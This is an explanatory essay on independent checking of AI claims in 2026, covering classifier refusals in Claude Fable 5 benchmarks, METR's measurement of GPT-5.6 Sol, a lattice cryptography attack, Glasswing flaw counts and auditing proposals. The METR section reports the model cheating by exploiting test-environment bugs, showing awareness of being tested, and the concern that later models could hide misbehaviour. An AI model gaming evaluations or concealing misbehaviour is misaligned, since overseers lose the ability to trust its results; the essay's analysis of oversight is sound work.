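Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which independent testers couldn't get. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that programs called *classifiers* screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

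Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models, according to The Batch. Vals AI's own notes, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), report only "a high rate of refusals" in those subjects and explain that the company used Opus 4.8 as a substitute. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with a score of 93.18% when the substitute was used, and 94th with 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

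Opus 4.8 could add points only on questions that Fable 5 had refused, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 38% of the test. Using Opus 4.8 for refused questions changed the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.2 points, so a reader who looked only at the index would hardly have noticed the refusals.

The higher GPQA score combines two models, and the lower one depends mainly on how often the classifiers were triggered, so neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The refusals are some evidence that the public product won't help with dangerous biology, but the test questions were undisguised, and a determined user would try other wording.

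Artificial Analysis, by contrast, included the substitute's answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the software sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The software recorded the switch only in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work.

The refusal rate also depends on the harness. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, refused 49.3% of one biology benchmark with one harness and 16.8% with another. A refusal rate therefore needs as much detail about the settings as any other score.

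Testers can at least count refusals. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic at first also altered the model's behaviour on questions about AI research without telling users, but within two days it had switched to a classifier for those questions too. Anyone who tested the model's research ability before the switch could have underestimated it without seeing anything wrong in the logs.

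The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, which conflicted with the foundation's rule against data retention. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Someone had evidently tested Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 by the time Opus 5 came out, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the models on that benchmark.

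The Batch argued that testing Fable 5 without its classifiers wouldn't settle the matter, because the public can't use that version. That makes sense for customers, but safety decisions also depend heavily on how the unfiltered model behaves, because a user may get past the classifiers or a thief may steal the weights. Testers would need to study the model both with and without its safeguards. Even then, Anthropic could change the classifiers after the tests.

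### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had fewer problems with access that month. It received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of them "railfree", which presumably means without the usual safeguards. METR wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so a model with an 11-hour horizon might finish an 11-hour task in a few minutes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

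GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
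| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks after discarding the cheating attempts.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense for a ranking, because a model shouldn't get credit for cheating. But the rule can make a model look safer than it is, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. Counting those attempts as successes can make it look less safe than it is, because it might also have failed. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

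METR still reached a verdict on safety. It didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which it could have consulted without testing the model. The verdict was probably right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

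METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and that OpenAI had reported incidents from its own use of the model. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol already showed considerable awareness that it was being tested. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test can't rule out hidden misbehaviour, because a checker would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

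The limits on publication mattered as much as the limits on measurement. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the text only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to interpret the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

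### A new attack on encryption

A group of outside experts had more freedom to publish when Anthropic found a new way to attack some lattice-based encryption, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to resist future quantum computers. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The group published its verdict two weeks later, on the same day Anthropic announced the results.

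A computer had checked the proofs, so the experts could concentrate on whether the attack threatened systems in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that it currently doesn't. The attack becomes far more efficient than earlier ones only as one dimension of the lattice grows very large. The two US standards it might affect, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep that dimension at 256 and add more components to increase security. Attacking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

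Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits likewise wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results don't break lattice cryptography. CIRG, more cautious about the future, expected someone to improve the attack soon and couldn't say whether this would make the standards easier to break. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new systems, choose the highest security level they can support, and make each system easy to replace.

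The panel could check the attack Anthropic gave it, but it could less easily check Anthropic's claims about attacks it hadn't found. Anthropic said it had no improved attack that would run on an ordinary computer, and none on lattices without the extra structure that the two standards use. To judge the significance of those claims, the panel would need to know how hard Anthropic had tried. CIRG urged AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Those details would show how many attempts were behind a report of finding nothing, although researchers with better ideas might still succeed.

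This was a favourable case for outside review because the experts had two weeks with the results before publication and the danger turned out to be remote. If the attack had been practical, publishing the proof for volunteers to check would also have given it to criminals.

### Counting software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected organisations a model that could find flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones. Such a model could help attackers as well as defenders, but Anthropic couldn't prove its claim by publishing flaws that nobody had fixed.

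Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that it says its model found. For each flaw, it first publishes only a *hash*, or checksum, of its report, and it reveals the details after the software's maintainers have had time to act. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the report. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, though, and most of the model's findings aren't in the ledger yet.

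In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, published a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The review counted 37,966 findings, of which only 7,349 were in the ledger and 217 were marked as fixed. It also questioned Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of the findings were real, because Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.

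*Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but misread some of them. Anthropic (2026) reported that the software's maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws, nearly three times VulnCheck's figure, which covered only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, which is the source of the 94.2% figure. Duplicates don't make that figure wrong, because a duplicate is still a real flaw.

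Readers can learn very little from the figure about the other 83% of the findings, because the firms gave priority to the ones that looked most serious instead of reviewing a random sample. Reports that skip this review may be much worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor flaws and hadn't decided on the other nine. According to VulnCheck, these reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves much of the checking to maintainers.

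VulnCheck was also too quick to treat its figures as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number of fixes depends largely on how fast maintainers work, and an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than a fixed one. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, but one would expect a similar result if defenders heard about the flaws first. The low count doesn't show what the same model could do for an attacker who kept its findings secret.

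The review still helped readers because it led others to look at what the 94.2% covered. But press coverage introduced a new mistake. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) wrote that the 4,866 reported flaws were almost 13% of the 5,276 relevant ones. They are 92% of those, and 13% of all 37,966 findings. Anthropic corrected some of its own figures that month. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

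### A false alarm about ransomware

People can also gain by overstating a danger. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company that stood to benefit if customers worried about such attacks.

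The 81% figure came from 2,811 attacks, 2,272 of which the researchers linked to criminal groups that used AI. Their table lists eight such groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers had therefore counted every attack by any group they decided had used AI, without showing that AI played a part in each one. If LockBit's 815 attacks were not counted as AI-linked, the share would fall to 52%.

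The evidence about the groups was also weak. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That prediction can't show what Akira did in 2023 and 2024. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper's findings almost complete nonsense and that fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. MIT Sloan removed the paper and promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. By then the paper had been public for nearly seven months. Its faults were visible in the text, so the critics didn't need special access to find them.

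They overturned the 80% figure but didn't replace it with a better one. Investigators rarely know what tools a criminal used to write an email or a program, so the true share could be small or just hard to measure. The withdrawal isn't evidence that criminals hardly use AI.

### Who should do the checking

One proposal is to give independent researchers legal protection and wider access. Someone who tests whether a model's safeguards can be defeated may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report problems privately. The main argument for it is that many people with different ideas will find weaknesses that one team misses.

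It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Developers could check people's identities and require them to report a weakness before publishing it, but this would exclude some of the volunteers the proposal is meant to help. Legal protection also wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model or a version without filters. A developer that invited everyone to test its safeguards might also receive more reports than it could read. KIberblick notes that curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in October because it was receiving an "avalanche" of them.

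Another approach is to hire professional auditors and give them confidential access. Auditors can test a model before release, handle hazardous questions and read internal records, which volunteers normally can't do. But the public has to trust people whose evidence it can't see. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol had most of these advantages, but OpenAI kept the right to block some conclusions. A better contract would let the developer remove trade secrets and hazardous details but not findings about risk, and would require the auditor to say how much the developer had removed. METR says OpenAI already followed something like the first rule informally, so writing it down should require little change from the company.

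Outside audits are also part of the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each have until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives later dates, in January, for control standards and board reviews.

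The companies will hire the auditors, so the conflicts of interest that affect other paid checkers apply here too. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but laws specify what those auditors must check and punish serious failures. The accord has no penalties, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Until the accord is binding, an auditor's strongest sanction is probably to resign publicly, which works only if its contract lets it explain why.

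Government institutes are a third option. A government can hold classified information about weapons, pay for tests without a developer's money and, if the law allows, demand access. It also answers to voters, at least indirectly. ARC Prize (2025) recommended a federal centre for AI benchmarking alongside a variety of independent testers. It said that the White House had adopted both ideas in its AI Action Plan that July. The policy may still be a good one, but the foundation could benefit from it as an independent tester.

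National interests could influence a government institute's verdicts. ARC Prize argued that the United States should lead on AI standards partly because a system led by China could disadvantage American companies. An institute with that mission might hesitate to declare an American model unsafe while a Chinese competitor was catching up. A later government could also cut the institute's budget or replace its leaders. Publishing the methods and the reasons for each verdict would make such pressure easier to notice, but some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

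Much of the disagreement is about which of these weaknesses matters most. People who distrust developers and governments tend to prefer many independent testers, while those who worry most about leaks prefer a few auditors with strict security. The right choice depends on whether testing the claim requires access to secrets. In the table, "accountability" means how important it is that someone is answerable for a wrong verdict.

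| Claim | Access needed | Hazard | Speed needed | Accountability | Community checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released model reached a score on a public test | The model and its settings | Low | Weeks are usually fine | Low | Suffices |
| A published proof is correct | The proof | Usually low | Weeks are usually fine | Low | Suffices, if a computer can check it |
| A published statistic about AI-enabled crime is sound | The paper and its data | Usually low | Before governments or companies act on it | Medium | Suffices to expose bad methods, but rarely finds the true figure |
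| A new attack threatens encryption in use | The full method | High if the attack is practical | Before publication | High | Helps, after trusted experts have seen it |
| A model finds real software flaws | Reports of unfixed flaws | High until someone fixes them | Before attackers find them | Medium | Helps, once the details are public |
| A released model's safeguards work | The model and permission to test it | Medium to high | Before release and after every change | High | Helps: it can find failures but can't rule them out |
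| An unreleased model lacks a dangerous ability | The model without its filters, and hazardous questions | High | Before release | High | Fails |
| A model behaves safely inside the company | Internal logs and systems | High, and confidential | Continuously | High | Fails |
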